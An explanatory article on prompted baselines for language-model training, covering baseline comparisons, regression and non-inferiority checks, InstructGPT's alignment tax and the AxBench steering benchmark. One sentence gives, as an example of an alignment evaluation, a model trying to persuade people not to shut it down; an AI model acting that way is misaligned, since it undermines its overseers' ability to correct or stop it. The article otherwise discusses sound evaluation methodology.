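# Prompted baselines: choosing evaluations that training can improve, and checking for losses elsewhere

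## What a prompted baseline is and how it is used to choose evaluations

A prompted baseline is the score a language model gets on a test when its instructions simply ask for the behaviour the test measures. Researchers record this score before training the model, because training that does no better than a paragraph of instructions has added little. The score also helps them choose which tests to aim the training at. As a rule of thumb, the better targets are tests on which the model does badly even when the instructions spell out what to do. This is not an established result, since a low score has several possible causes, and some of them make a test worthless as a target.

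An evaluation is a test for an AI system. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes evaluations in terms of tasks and graders. Each task has a defined input and criteria for success. A grader scores the output, and can be a few lines of code, another language model working from a rubric, or a person. For example, a test of honesty might put 200 misleading questions to a model and report the share of answers that the grader accepts.

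The prompt is the text a model receives before it answers. It contains the user's question and often a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that whoever deploys the model places before the conversation. Changing the prompt leaves the model itself unchanged, whereas fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller set of examples and alters its weights, the numbers that determine its output. Some fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes its own attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the attempts that a grader scored highly.

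### Three baselines

The untrained baseline is the starting model's score with no special prompt. Subtracting it from the trained model's score shows how much the behaviour changed, but not whether the change required training. The prompted baseline is the same starting model's score with a prompt that asks for the behaviour, so subtracting it instead shows what training added beyond prompting. The compute-matched baseline is the score of a second model, trained from the same starting model with the same amount of computation but without the data under study. Almost any further training can shift a score, so comparing the two trained models isolates the effect of the data.

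At OpenAI, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, mixed a small amount of data on traits such as honesty and openness to correction into a model's RL training. They compared the result with control models that had the same starting point and the same RL compute.

*Prompt-Robust Language Models* (2026) contains all three comparisons. On a measure of overlap with a reference answer that runs from 0 to 1, the small model Llama 3.2 1B scored 0.051 as it stood, 0.192 with four worked examples in its prompt, and 0.479 after fine-tuning. For one of the study's four models, though, examples in the prompt scored higher than fine-tuning. The study then tested further training meant to make the models less sensitive to wording. It compared this with ordinary fine-tuning for a matching number of steps, to check that the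 gains did not come merely from extra training steps.

Beating the prompted baseline does not show which part of the training helped. In *MathShikkha* (2026), a study of mathematics problems in Bangla, fine-tuning on worked solutions raised Mathstral 7B's score from 6.19% to 43.64%. But fine-tuning on answers alone also beat prompting by a wide margin, so *MathShikkha* does not credit the worked solutions on this evidence and relies on matched training runs to test whether they helped.

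Usage of the term varies. *A Small Model Asks Better* (2026) compares fine-tuned models that write clarifying questions with seven "prompted baselines", which range from small open models to GPT-5.6 Sol. This comparison is sensible for choosing which model to deploy, but it mixes the effect of training with differences between models. To measure the effect of training alone, the prompted baseline has to be the model that training started from.

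### The four-way comparison

Testing the original model and the trained model, each with and without the prompt, gives four scores. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Returns*, report all four for a method that trains a model to manage without a helpful prompt. The original model reads the prompt and acts as teacher. A student model works without the prompt and is trained to match the teacher's output word by word. The table gives two of their results, in per cent, for medical exam questions and for Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes.

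| Test and model | Original, plain | Original, prompted | Trained, plain | Trained, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions, Llama 3.1 8B | 65.8 | 79.2 | 77.1 | 75.0 |
| Sokoban, Qwen3 4B | 5.5 | 43.0 | 51.8 | 40.6 |

On the medical questions, the trained model scored 11.3 points above the original model without the prompt and 2.1 points below the original with it. That is close to success for this method, since the prompted model was the teacher, but a reader who saw only the first figure would think the training had added medical competence. On Sokoban, the trained model beat the prompted original by 8.8 points. Adding the prompt back to the trained model lowered its score on both tests, by 11.2 points on Sokoban. Wang and colleagues used a single training run per setting and only 128 Sokoban games, so a gap of two or three points on Sokoban means little. The harm from restoring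 the prompt is harder to dismiss because it recurred in 8 of their 14 configurations.

In other cases, the gains from prompting and training add up. *Bridging the Plausibility-Validity Gap by Fine-Tuning a Reasoning-Enhanced LLM for Chemical Synthesis* (2025) reports that fine-tuning raised the share of chemically valid answers by 56.4 points under a basic prompt, from 15.7% to 72.1%, and by 47.1 points under an optimised prompt, to 97.4%. The better prompt had already provided some of the improvement that training would otherwise have made, but far from all of it.

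The four scores are comparable only if the prompts suit both models. In *Augur* (2026), the same fine-tuned model scored 73% with the prompt used in deployment and 0% with a generic one, because training had tied its answer format to the deployment prompt. *VeriInteresting* (2026), on writing code for hardware design, found that the best prompts for an original model often made its fine-tuned version perform worse.

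### Why a low prompted score is attractive

Suppose that a researcher trains one model and measures it on two tests. The numbers are invented.

| | Plain | Prompted | Trained | Gain over plain | Gain over prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test A | 40 | 85 | 88 | 48 | 3 |
| Test B | 20 | 25 | 60 | 40 | 35 |

Test A looks like the greater success when the trained model is compared with the plain model. The order reverses when the comparison is with the prompted model, because an instruction alone produces nearly all of the gain on test A.

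The reversal is partly due to headroom, the distance between a baseline score and the best possible score. If both tests have a maximum score of 100, the prompted model has 15 points of headroom on test A and 75 on test B, so no training method could have gained more than 15 points on test A. Headroom doesn't explain the whole reversal, because training also closed a larger share of the remaining gap on test B (almost half) than on test A (a fifth).

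Anthropic advises teams that build AI agents to leave headroom in tests meant to drive improvement. These tests should start at a low pass rate, because as scores near the top, large improvements in ability change the score only slightly. This advice is about low scores in general, not the prompted score specifically.

The prompted score helps show what a model could learn from training. On test A, an instruction raised the score from 40 to 85, so the model could already produce most of the wanted answers and lacked only the cue. Training might then raise the score just by teaching the model to supply the cue itself, for example by recognising the style of question in which an examiner is looking for candour. On the test, this would look the same as a general change in behaviour. On test B, including the cue in the prompt raises the score by only five points. Training that taught the model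 only to guess what the examiner wants should therefore stall at around 25, so a score of 60 would need another explanation.

The worry is most serious for what *When can we trust model evaluations?* calls an alignment evaluation, a test of the circumstances in which a model would actually try to do something, such as persuading people not to shut it down. Researchers use such a test to learn what the model does when nobody has hinted at the right answer. Even so, a higher score on test B does not prove a general change, because the model may have learned some other narrow trick. To find out, researchers need a held-out evaluation, one that they did not use while developing the method.

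A fair objection to the rule is that training can still be useful when the prompted score is high. Wang and colleagues point out that keeping a long prompt slows the model down, costs money and may expose sensitive instructions to users. A developer may also want a behaviour to hold when a customer writes a system prompt that omits the request. For that developer, the plain model is the realistic alternative, and the 48 points on test A are worth having. The prompted baseline is the right comparison when the claim is that training achieved something that prompting could not.

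"Robust" has three meanings that can be confused here, two describing tests and one describing models. A test like B is robust in the narrow sense that an instruction is not enough to pass it. *SedarEval* (2025) uses the word statistically, for a benchmark that ranks models consistently. It checks this by comparing the rankings from two separate sets of questions drawn from a pool of 1,000, and consistency improved as the sets grew. A 20-question test on which the prompted model gets five right would have a low prompted score but very poor reliability. In work on security and safety, robustness usually means a model's resistance to attack. Jagadeesh and colleagues, for instance, ask how well a model's good behaviour holds up against adversarial prompts and harmful fine-tuning.

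### Other reasons for a low score

The argument for test B assumes that the prompt adequately described the desired behavior to the model, and that the description was not enough to produce that behavior. At least four other causes can lead to the same result.

A model may fail an evaluation because it lacks the ability being tested. If it cannot do long division, a clearer prompt will not help. *Turn Eval Results Into a Better Model* records the advice of Will Brown and Florian Brand of Prime Intellect, who recommend further training only where the model scores above 0 and below 100. RL in particular needs some successes to reinforce. Repeated attempts help distinguish a skill the model shows unreliably from one it does not have.

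A low score may be the fault of the grader or the test environment. Erkan, writing for the German company Aleph Alpha, describes a model that answers "It is Berlin" and scores zero because the grader expects the city's name after a row of hash signs. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published computational results, rose from 42% to 95% after staff corrected over-strict grading and ambiguous tasks and gave the model a less restrictive software set-up. Brown and Brand show that a score on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, rose from 46.3% to 60.97% when the time limits were made five times longer. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, raised one model's score on school mathematics problems from 0.232 to 0.566 by changing only the rule that extracts the final answer from the text. Anthropic considers that when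 a current leading model scores zero over many attempts, the cause is more often a broken task than an incapable model.

A low score from one hurried prompt is poor evidence of what prompting can achieve, because the prompt may be weak. Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2025) found that optimising the prompt separately for each model greatly changed the ranking of the models.

The request may instead conflict with earlier training. When Jagadeesh and colleagues gave models personas designed to draw out bad health advice, the model trained on beneficial traits was less affected than its compute-matched control. Prompts for helpful health answers improved both models about equally. So a model can be fully able to do a task and still score low because earlier training conflicts with the instruction.

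A low score caused by a broken grader or a careless prompt can't be used, and someone has to read the model's answers to rule out these causes. If the cause is a missing ability or a conflict with earlier training, the test may still be a reasonable target. A gain then means that the model has acquired the missing skill or, if there was a conflict, that it has unlearned something it was taught, which may itself be a loss.

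Choosing the tests with the lowest scores favours those that are broken or that scored low by chance. *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (2026), a benchmark on seeing through insincere politeness, ran one unchanged model 62 times on the same 216 questions. Its scores averaged 38.6% and ranged from 34.3% to 41.7%. If the worst of those runs were the baseline, a new run would be expected to show an apparent gain of about four points with no training. Measuring the baseline again after choosing the test removes this error.

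### Regressions, and why "no significant drop" is weak evidence

Training that improves the target evaluation may also cause a regression, which is a loss in some other ability or behaviour. Anthropic advises teams to keep running tests that the system already passes nearly every time, so that any drop is easy to see. It also advises testing for a behaviour both where it should occur and where it should not, because an agent that gets credit only for searching the web when it should may end up searching for almost everything.

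A model can lose correct answers even when its overall score rises or stays the same. In *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers*, the original model answered 88 questions correctly. Fine-tuning on examples added 67 correct answers but lost 21 of the original 88. Singh compared compressed language models with their originals and found 145 comparisons in which the overall accuracy was identical. In 128 of them, the two models got different questions right.

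For tests outside the target, a report of "no significant drop" means only that the data could not exclude a true difference of zero. In an invented example, a model answers 280 of 400 questions correctly before training and 276 afterwards, having lost 30 correct answers and gained 26. The score has fallen by one point, and the 95% confidence interval, the range of true changes that fit the data reasonably well, runs from a loss of about 4.7 points to a gain of about 2.7. The drop is not significant, but a true loss of four points is still possible. A smaller test would make a significant drop even harder to find, so a careless researcher could pass any check by asking too few questions.

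Medical researchers have often made this mistake. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 reports that investigated or concluded that treatments were equivalent. Of these, 59 claimed equivalence because an ordinary test for a difference was non-significant. The remedy is to set a non-inferiority margin in advance, which is the largest loss the researchers will tolerate. They must then show with sufficient certainty that the true loss is no larger than the margin (Axelsson, 2025, *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions*). The European Medicines Agency requires the whole confidence interval to lie on the acceptable side of the margin. In the invented case, a margin of two points would leave it unclear whether the loss is acceptable, because the interval extends to a loss of 4.7 points.

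The burden of proof is now on whoever claims there was no loss, and meeting it takes many questions. Singh estimates that showing two models to be within two points of each other on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, typically takes about 2,164 questions, even if the true difference is zero. That estimate comes from compressed models, and training that changes more answers would require more questions. Singh also audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original, and none had stated a numerical margin in advance.

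Losses can still accumulate when each one is within the margin. Axelsson warns that if treatment B is non-inferior to A, and C is non-inferior to B, C may still be worse than A by more than the margin. The same applies to a model trained in several rounds. If a developer tolerates a two-point loss in each of five rounds, the model could lose ten points without failing a check, unless the developer also compares each new version with the original model.

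## The first prompted baselines: Anthropic's 2021 prompt and InstructGPT

An Anthropic paper from December 2021 and an OpenAI paper from March 2022 are early examples of comparing training with a prompt. Their models were far weaker than current ones, so their scores are a poor guide to what a prompt would achieve today. But both papers also looked for losses on other tests, and later studies still make much the same comparisons.

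### A prompt of 4,600 words

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic wanted a text assistant that was helpful, honest and harmless. Their starting models could only continue text, and such a model may respond to a question with a list of similar questions. So they wrote a prompt of about 4,600 words, made up of 14 sample conversations with a polite and careful assistant. In one, a person asks about the 1996 general election in Bangladesh, and the assistant suggests looking it up because its memory is hazy. When the person says they have no internet access, the assistant gives its best recollection and asks them to check the facts later. Given these conversations followed by a new question, a model tends to continue in the same manner.

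Askell and colleagues began with prompting because it was the simplest method available. A prompt needs only a small amount of good text, and anyone can read it to see what the model is asked to do. The researchers wanted a baseline for judging more elaborate methods, and did not expect prompting to produce a fully aligned assistant, meaning one that reliably acts on human values.

Their main test paired each question with a good answer and a bad one. For each answer, they calculated how much more probable the model made it when the question came first:

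score = log p(answer | question) − log p(answer)

The model passed if the good answer had the higher score. Raw probability would have been a misleading score because long answers are less probable than short ones, whatever their quality. The test shows which of two ready-made answers scores higher, but the model might write something different itself.

The models ranged from 13 million to 52 billion parameters (another word for weights). Larger models did better even without the prompt, and the prompt also helped them more. Both trends raise the prompted baseline as models grow, so a test that leaves plenty of room to improve on the prompted score for one generation of models may leave little for the next.

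In a footnote, Askell and colleagues came close to the rule of thumb about low prompted scores. They inferred that TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, was not a hard target because a prompt had succeeded on it. But they were commenting on one test and did not propose a general way of choosing evaluations.

Anthropic also ran other tests with and without the prompt to see whether it made the models worse at other tasks. Small models wrote noticeably worse code when the prompt's 14 conversations came first, while large models coded about as well as before. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the prompt caused a small loss. The paper's abstract concludes that such modest interventions do not compromise the performance of large models, which fits the coding result better than the Lambada one. Because a prompt can also lower scores, a trained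 model that loses a little on Lambada may still be no worse than the prompted one.

### Context distillation

A 4,600-word prompt takes up much of the text that a model can handle at once. Askell and colleagues therefore introduced context distillation, which trains a model to behave as if the prompt were present. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) describes the same arrangement of teacher and student that Wang and colleagues used. Training minimises this loss:

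L(θ) = D_KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X) )

Here C is the prompt and X is the text that follows it. The original model, with the prompt, gives X the probability p₀(X | C). The model in training has weights θ and gives X the probability p_θ(X) without seeing C. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is the average of log(p₀(X | C) / p_θ(X)) over all possible continuations X, each weighted by p₀(X | C).

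Suppose only two replies are possible, and the prompted teacher gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. A student that gives each reply a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19. If training moves the student's probabilities to 0.7 and 0.3, the loss falls to about 0.03. The loss reaches zero only when the student's probabilities match the teacher's.

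The prompted score is therefore the goal of this training, as it was for Wang and colleagues, rather than a minimum to exceed. The loss rewards copying the teacher's mistakes as much as its good answers, so it doesn't push the student to do better than the teacher. On the test of paired answers, the distilled models did about as well as the prompted ones. This made the prompt unnecessary but didn't show that training could improve on it. The distinction between a goal and a minimum also matters in character training, where developers distil a written persona into a model.

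Researchers have since changed both the method and its purpose. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026), the student writes answers without the prompt, and training compares its probabilities with the prompted teacher's along those answers. The paper also reverses the KL divergence, weighting by the student's probabilities, so the largest penalties fall on text that the student produces and the prompted teacher would not. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) contrasts its aim of teaching a model new facts from documents with the work of Askell and colleagues, who built one fixed text into the model for every training example. According to its title, the method preserves "post-training capabilities", the abilities a model gained from earlier fine-tuning.

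### InstructGPT against a prompted GPT-3

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, treated the prompted score as a baseline to beat. They started from GPT-3, an OpenAI model with up to 175 billion parameters, trained to predict the next word of internet text. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers to requests, many of which came from OpenAI's customers, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate these answers. The contractors then ranked between four and nine outputs for each request. The researchers trained a separate reward model to predict these rankings and used it as the grader for RL. OpenAI called the result InstructGPT.

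The prompted baseline was GPT-3 with a short passage of examples before each request to get it to follow instructions. Two authors held a contest to find the passage. Each spent an hour experimenting and submitted two candidates, and the one that gave GPT-3 the highest reward model score won. This was fair to the baseline because prompting and training both aimed at the same score. But much less effort went into the prompt, which was chosen from four candidates, than into training, which took 256,000 rounds of RL.

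The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT's output to plain GPT-3's in 85% of comparisons (±3 points) and to prompted GPT-3's in 71% (±4 points). On the Elo scale used for chess ratings, these rates correspond to leads of about 300 and 155 points. By this rough conversion, a prompt found in an hour closed nearly half the gap between plain GPT-3 and InstructGPT. The remaining gap is harder to explain as something a few examples could have supplied, though a longer search might have found a better prompt.

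Ouyang and colleagues tested the models on requests from customers whose data they had not used in training. They also checked the results with a second group of contractors, who had produced none of the training data and whose preferences were similar to the first group's. Customers had written the test requests for early versions of InstructGPT, which probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but the results were much the same on requests written for GPT-3 itself. The researchers left the prompted baseline out of that test because customers had already worded those requests to suit GPT-3.

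The prompted baseline also helped judge other kinds of training. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3 on FLAN and another on T0, two public collections of language tasks, using about a million examples from each. On customers' requests, both models did better than plain GPT-3 but only about as well as GPT-3 with the winning prompt. A comparison with plain GPT-3 alone would have made this training look like a success.

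For toxic language, the paper includes the kind of four-way comparison described earlier, plus a third instruction asking for bad behaviour. Both models have 175 billion parameters. An automatic service rated the toxicity of each model's continuations of 5,000 text openings. Higher scores are worse.

| Instruction | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.234 |
| Be polite, respectful and unbiased | 0.233 | 0.196 |
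| Be as biased and offensive as possible | 0.285 | 0.400 |

Asking GPT-3 to be respectful made no difference to its toxicity, and neither did training by itself, but the two together reduced it. The last row suggests that this was because training had made the model better at following instructions, including instructions to be offensive. Someone who saw only the results with the respectful prompt might have concluded that training had made the model more respectful in general.

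Ouyang and colleagues' results on TruthfulQA complicate the inference in Askell and colleagues' footnote. One of their prompts told the model to reply "I have no comment" unless it was completely certain. With this prompt, the share of plain GPT-3's answers that an automatic grader judged true rose from 28% to 57%, but the share judged both true and informative fell from 25% to 23%. A prompt was enough to reduce falsehoods, but not to get more answers that were also informative.

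OpenAI's announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), described InstructGPT's training as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out by prompting alone. OpenAI argued that the training taught the model little that was new, because it used less than 2% of the computation and data of GPT-3's original training. If this is right, the gap between prompted GPT-3 and InstructGPT mostly reflects the limits of prompting at the time, and a low prompted score should not be read as a sign that the model lacked the ability.

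### The alignment tax

Ouyang and colleagues also found that InstructGPT had become worse at some standard language tests, a loss they called an "alignment tax". According to Wiktionary's *alignment tax*, the first recorded use is in a 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. The LessWrong entry *Alignment Tax* defines the term more broadly as the extra burden of making a system aligned compared with building an unaligned one, including developers' time and computing power. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, one of the leaders of the InstructGPT project, separates performance, development and time-to-deployment taxes. A regression check measures only the performance tax. Leike roughly guesses that developing InstructGPT cost between 5% and 20% as much as developing GPT-3.

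The performance tax matters commercially because customers may choose a less aligned model that is better at their task. Leike suggests measuring it by the extra computation needed to recover the lost performance. If the aligned model must generate two answers and keep the better one in order to match the original model, the tax is 100%.

To reduce the losses, Ouyang and colleagues mixed ordinary text from GPT-3's original training data into the RL. The training then maximised the average of this quantity, where x is a request, y is the model's answer and z is a piece of the original text:

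reward(x, y) − β log[ π_RL(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x) ] + γ log π_RL(z)

π_RL is the model in training, and π_SFT is the model that had learned to imitate the contractors' answers. The β term penalises drifting away from that earlier model. The γ term rewards the model for still predicting ordinary text well. They set β to 0.02 and γ to 27.8, and used eight pieces of original text for every round of RL, which doubled the training time. The contractors' preferences barely changed. The table shows scores out of 100 for the largest models, without worked examples in the prompt.

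| Test | GPT-3 | RL alone | RL with original text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2 (reading comprehension) | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| French-to-English translation | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |

The mixture more than made up the loss on HellaSwag and recovered most of it on SQuAD and translation, but on DROP it recovered only about two of the 14 points lost. With worked examples in the prompt, it recovered most of the loss on DROP too, scoring 33.3 against 27.8 for RL alone and 35.3 for GPT-3. Part of the original loss may therefore have come from failing to recognise what sort of answer the test required. The result of a regression check depends on the prompt, as a prompted baseline's score does.

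A simpler remedy would have been to increase β, which holds the model closer to where it started. Ouyang and colleagues tried this on their 1.3-billion-parameter model, with values up to 100 times the usual one, but scores on DROP and SQuAD never fully recovered and the reward fell considerably. Later researchers have tried other ways to limit such losses, including changing the training data.

The researchers also used DROP and SQuAD to choose γ, so results on those two tests are weaker evidence that the remedy works in general. HellaSwag and translation are better evidence, because the researchers did not report tuning γ on them.

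By 2022, one study had both compared training with a prompted model and looked for losses elsewhere. It chose its targets based on what customers were asking for, not on the prompted score, and it did not set a non-inferiority margin. The paper's abstract reports "minimal performance regressions", and OpenAI said in its announcement that there was no need to compromise on GPT-3's capabilities. Leike later wrote that the mixture had mostly but not entirely removed the losses, which fits the figures better, since the DROP score had fallen from 27.5 to 15.2.

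## AxBench: model-steering methods measured against a prompt

Researchers who study the inner workings of models can also change a model's behaviour without prompting or fine-tuning, by steering it, which means altering the numbers it computes as it writes. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) noted in *AXBENCH* that earlier benchmarks had covered only a few steering methods on a very small scale. Their benchmark, AxBench, compared eight steering methods with three kinds of fine-tuning and with a prompt that asked for the result. The prompt had the highest average score.

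### How steering works

Each layer of a language model turns every word or piece of a word into a long list of numbers, its activations. The simplest kind of steering adds another list of numbers, the steering vector v, to the activations h at one layer:

h → h + αv

The steering factor α sets how strongly the steering vector v is applied, and the model's weights stay the same. The DiffMean method computes v by averaging the activations over texts that contain a concept and subtracting the average over texts that don't. Other methods learn v from example answers. If v represents the Golden Gate Bridge, a model asked for a recipe should work the bridge into its reply.

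Too much steering ruins the text. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gives an example in which a model continues the words "She saw a" while being steered towards hair. At a well-chosen strength the model describes a girl whose hair is a mess, but at a high strength it repeats "hair" over and over.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a shallow network that learns to represent a model's activations as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Many features respond to a recognisable concept, and each feature has its own steering vector, so an SAE provides thousands of them without anyone collecting examples of each concept.

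### How AxBench tests a method

Wu and colleagues used Google's Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. For each of two layers in each model, they drew 500 concepts from a public list of SAE features labelled by a language model. Each concept had 144 training examples. Half were answers to instructions that GPT-4o-mini wrote to include the concept, and half were ordinary answers from the Gemma model.

To test a steering method, the researchers gave the model ten everyday instructions per concept and tried 14 steering factors. They picked the factor that scored best on five of the instructions and reported its score on the other five. For the prompted baseline, a language model wrote a prompt for each concept, and the researchers put it before the instruction. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026), which repeated the procedure, gives an example prompt that begins by telling the model it "must always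 incorporate the concept of baseball" into its responses. The researchers did not run a similar search over prompts, so a better prompt might have scored higher.

Another language model acted as judge and gave each answer three ratings of 0, 1 or 2. They cover how well the answer includes the concept (c), how closely it relates to the instruction (i) and how fluent it is (f). The score is the harmonic mean of the three:

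score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f), or 0 if any rating is 0

The table compares it with an ordinary average.

| Answer | Concept | Instruction | Fluency | Ordinary average | AxBench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer, concept missing | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.33 | 0 |
| Concept present, text unreadable | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.33 | 0 |
| Concept present, text awkward | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 | 1.5 |
| Concept weak, otherwise good | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.67 | 1.5 |
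| Mediocre in every respect | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A method that adds the concept but destroys fluency therefore scores 0. In one real case from Jørgensen and Hansen, a model steered towards China recommended the sights of Beijing when asked what to see in Montgomery, Alabama. It got 2 for the concept but 0 for the instruction, so its overall score was 0. In another, a model steered towards alcohol correctly translated "good evening" into French and then added a warning about drinking. Its ratings of 2, 2 and 1 gave an overall score of 1.5.

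The score therefore includes a small, lenient regression check. The instruction rating mainly measures whether an answer is on topic, so an answer can become less accurate without losing points. A model steered towards ornithology wrote that Walt Disney began life as a plain, mousey-looking bird, and the judge still gave it 1 for following the instruction. The harmonic mean also lets gains offset losses. If an answer's ratings change from 1, 2 and 2 to 2, 1 and 2, its score stays at 1.5 even though it has become less relevant. A non-inferiority margin on relevance could have caught that loss.

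### The prompt's lead

The table gives scores out of 2 for the prompt and seven of the other methods, averaged over the two sets of concepts for each model. LoRA and LoReFT are forms of fine-tuning that save compute by training only a small add-on to the model. ReFT-r1 is a steering method that Wu and colleagues introduced with the benchmark.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.71 | 1.07 |
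| LoReFT | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.68 | not tested |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| DiffMean | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| SAE | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Learned steering vector | 0.04 | 0.02 |

Averaged over both models, the prompt scored 0.894, LoReFT 0.741 and SAEs 0.165. The prompt beat SAEs on 94.5% of concepts, counting ties as half. The prompt and LoReFT were level on the 2B model, but the prompt led by about 0.3 points on the 9B model because its score rose by about half while LoReFT's barely changed. Askell and colleagues also found in 2021 that their prompt helped larger models more. The figures for full fine-tuning are less reliable than the rest because they cover only 20 concepts per layer on the smaller model.

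This result weakened any argument for steering based on a comparison with the unsteered model. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a similar benchmark with ratings from 0 to 4 and reported scores for both the unsteered model and a prompt. On Gemma 2 9B, DiffMean averaged 1.98, more than double the unsteered model's 0.81 but well below the prompt's 3.10.

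On AxBench's other task, recognising whether a text contains a concept, DiffMean scored 0.942, prompting 0.929 and SAEs 0.695, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AxBench therefore does not show that looking inside a model is useless. Wu and colleagues acknowledged that the SAE labels tended to describe particular words and miss broader ideas, and that the labels were partly responsible for the poor steering scores.

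### Two defences of sparse autoencoders

Arad and colleagues argued that AxBench had steered with the wrong SAE features. Some features mostly detect a concept in the input, others mostly make it appear in the output, and few do both. To find the second kind, they boosted each feature once while the model continued a neutral phrase, and measured how much more likely the feature's characteristic words became. They dropped the features that had little effect. On Gemma 2 9B, the remaining features averaged 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31, roughly three times AxBench's figures for SAEs (0.191 and 0.140). These scores made SAEs competitive with ReFT-r1 but were still about half the prompt's score.

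The comparison is also not tightly controlled. Arad and colleagues used the same model as AxBench but copied the prompt's scores, 1.075 and 1.072, from the original paper instead of rerunning the prompt. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge and had to sample new instructions because Wu and colleagues had not released theirs. When they dropped a feature, they also removed its concept from the average, whereas the prompt's 1.075 covers all 500 concepts, including any that are hard for every method.

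Arad and colleagues also calculated the score differently. By later accounts, AxBench takes the harmonic mean of each answer's ratings and then averages across answers. Arad and colleagues first averaged each rating over a concept's five answers and then took the harmonic mean, which can never give a lower score. Suppose one fluent answer contains the concept but ignores the instruction (2, 0, 2), and another follows the instruction but omits the concept (0, 2, 2). AxBench's method gives both answers 0, so their average is 0. Averaging first gives ratings of 1, 1 and 2, and a score of 1.2.

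These differences matter because the SAEs' scores were already higher, at 0.293 for layer 20 and 0.387 for layer 31, before Arad and colleagues removed any features. Selection raised those scores by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. The researchers suggest the different instructions or an unstable judge explain the higher starting scores. The order of averaging probably contributed too.

Jørgensen and Hansen went further and claimed in their subtitle that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) "*can* outperform simple baselines". They replaced the automatic labels with tags, such as "baseball", that people had given to posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, and kept the features that best matched a tag. With these features, SAE steering on Gemma 2 9B came close to AxBench's LoRA score and matched it on several forums. They were more modest in the text of the paper, where they wrote that the method is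 "still not fully competitive with prompting".

Jørgensen and Hansen's comparison with the prompt was fairer than their comparison with LoRA. They reran the prompt on the same model, with the same 20 instructions and a judge from the GPT-4o family, but took the LoRA score from AxBench, which used the old concepts. The prompt's score also went up, possibly because the new concepts were simpler. LoRA might have done better on them too, so the claim that SAEs match it is doubtful. On the concept rating alone, SAEs scored almost as well as the prompt, so most of the gap must have come from lost relevance and fluency, the part of the score that works as a regression check.

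The same paper raises two objections to AxBench. Its judge sometimes missed an obvious concept; for example, it gave 0 to a model steered towards Spain that had written a code comment in Spanish. In a small trial, Danish students rated some answers more generously than the judge did, though the trial gave no clear evidence that the judge favoured one method over another. Jørgensen and Hansen also suggest that the comparison with a prompt can seem unfair, since developers train these models to follow instructions. That objection is reasonable if the aim is to learn what a feature represents, but if the aim is to choose a method to use, the comparison has to include the prompt because of that training. They seem to accept this, since they describe steering as controlled damage to the model and see its main value in research.

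### Better steering, and losses the score leaves out

*Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which shares some authors with AxBench, introduced RePS, a steering method that trains on pairs of answers to the same instruction. Training raises the probability of the answer containing the concept when the vector is added, and of the ordinary answer when the vector's direction is removed. On Gemma 2 2B, the best versions scored 0.798 and 0.805 on the two sets of concepts, compared with 0.698 and 0.731 for the prompt. On larger models the prompt still scored higher, with 1.075 against 0.892 on one of the 9B sets and 1.547 against 1.269 on Gemma 3 27B.

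The prompt's advantage also depends on how specific the target is. Xu and colleagues sorted their targets into three levels. For a personality trait such as autonomy, the answer only has to express the trait at the first level. At the second, it has to do so in a specified way, such as through self-directed choices, and at the third it has to use particular wording, such as "self-authored". The table gives their personality results for Gemma 2 9B, scored out of 4.

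| Level of target | Prompt | DiffMean | RePS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Express the trait | 2.99 | 3.10 | 3.04 |
| Express it in a given way | 3.21 | 3.10 | 3.48 |
| Use a particular expression | 3.17 | 0.05 | 2.12 |

Steering matched or beat the prompt on broad traits but failed on exact wording, which is easy to request and hard to produce by pushing activations in one direction. Xu and colleagues think this helps explain why prompting did so well on AxBench, whose concepts often concern particular words. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports similar results. Its new steering method did worse than prompting on AxBench but better on tests of truthfulness, personality and emotion, on all three models it covered.

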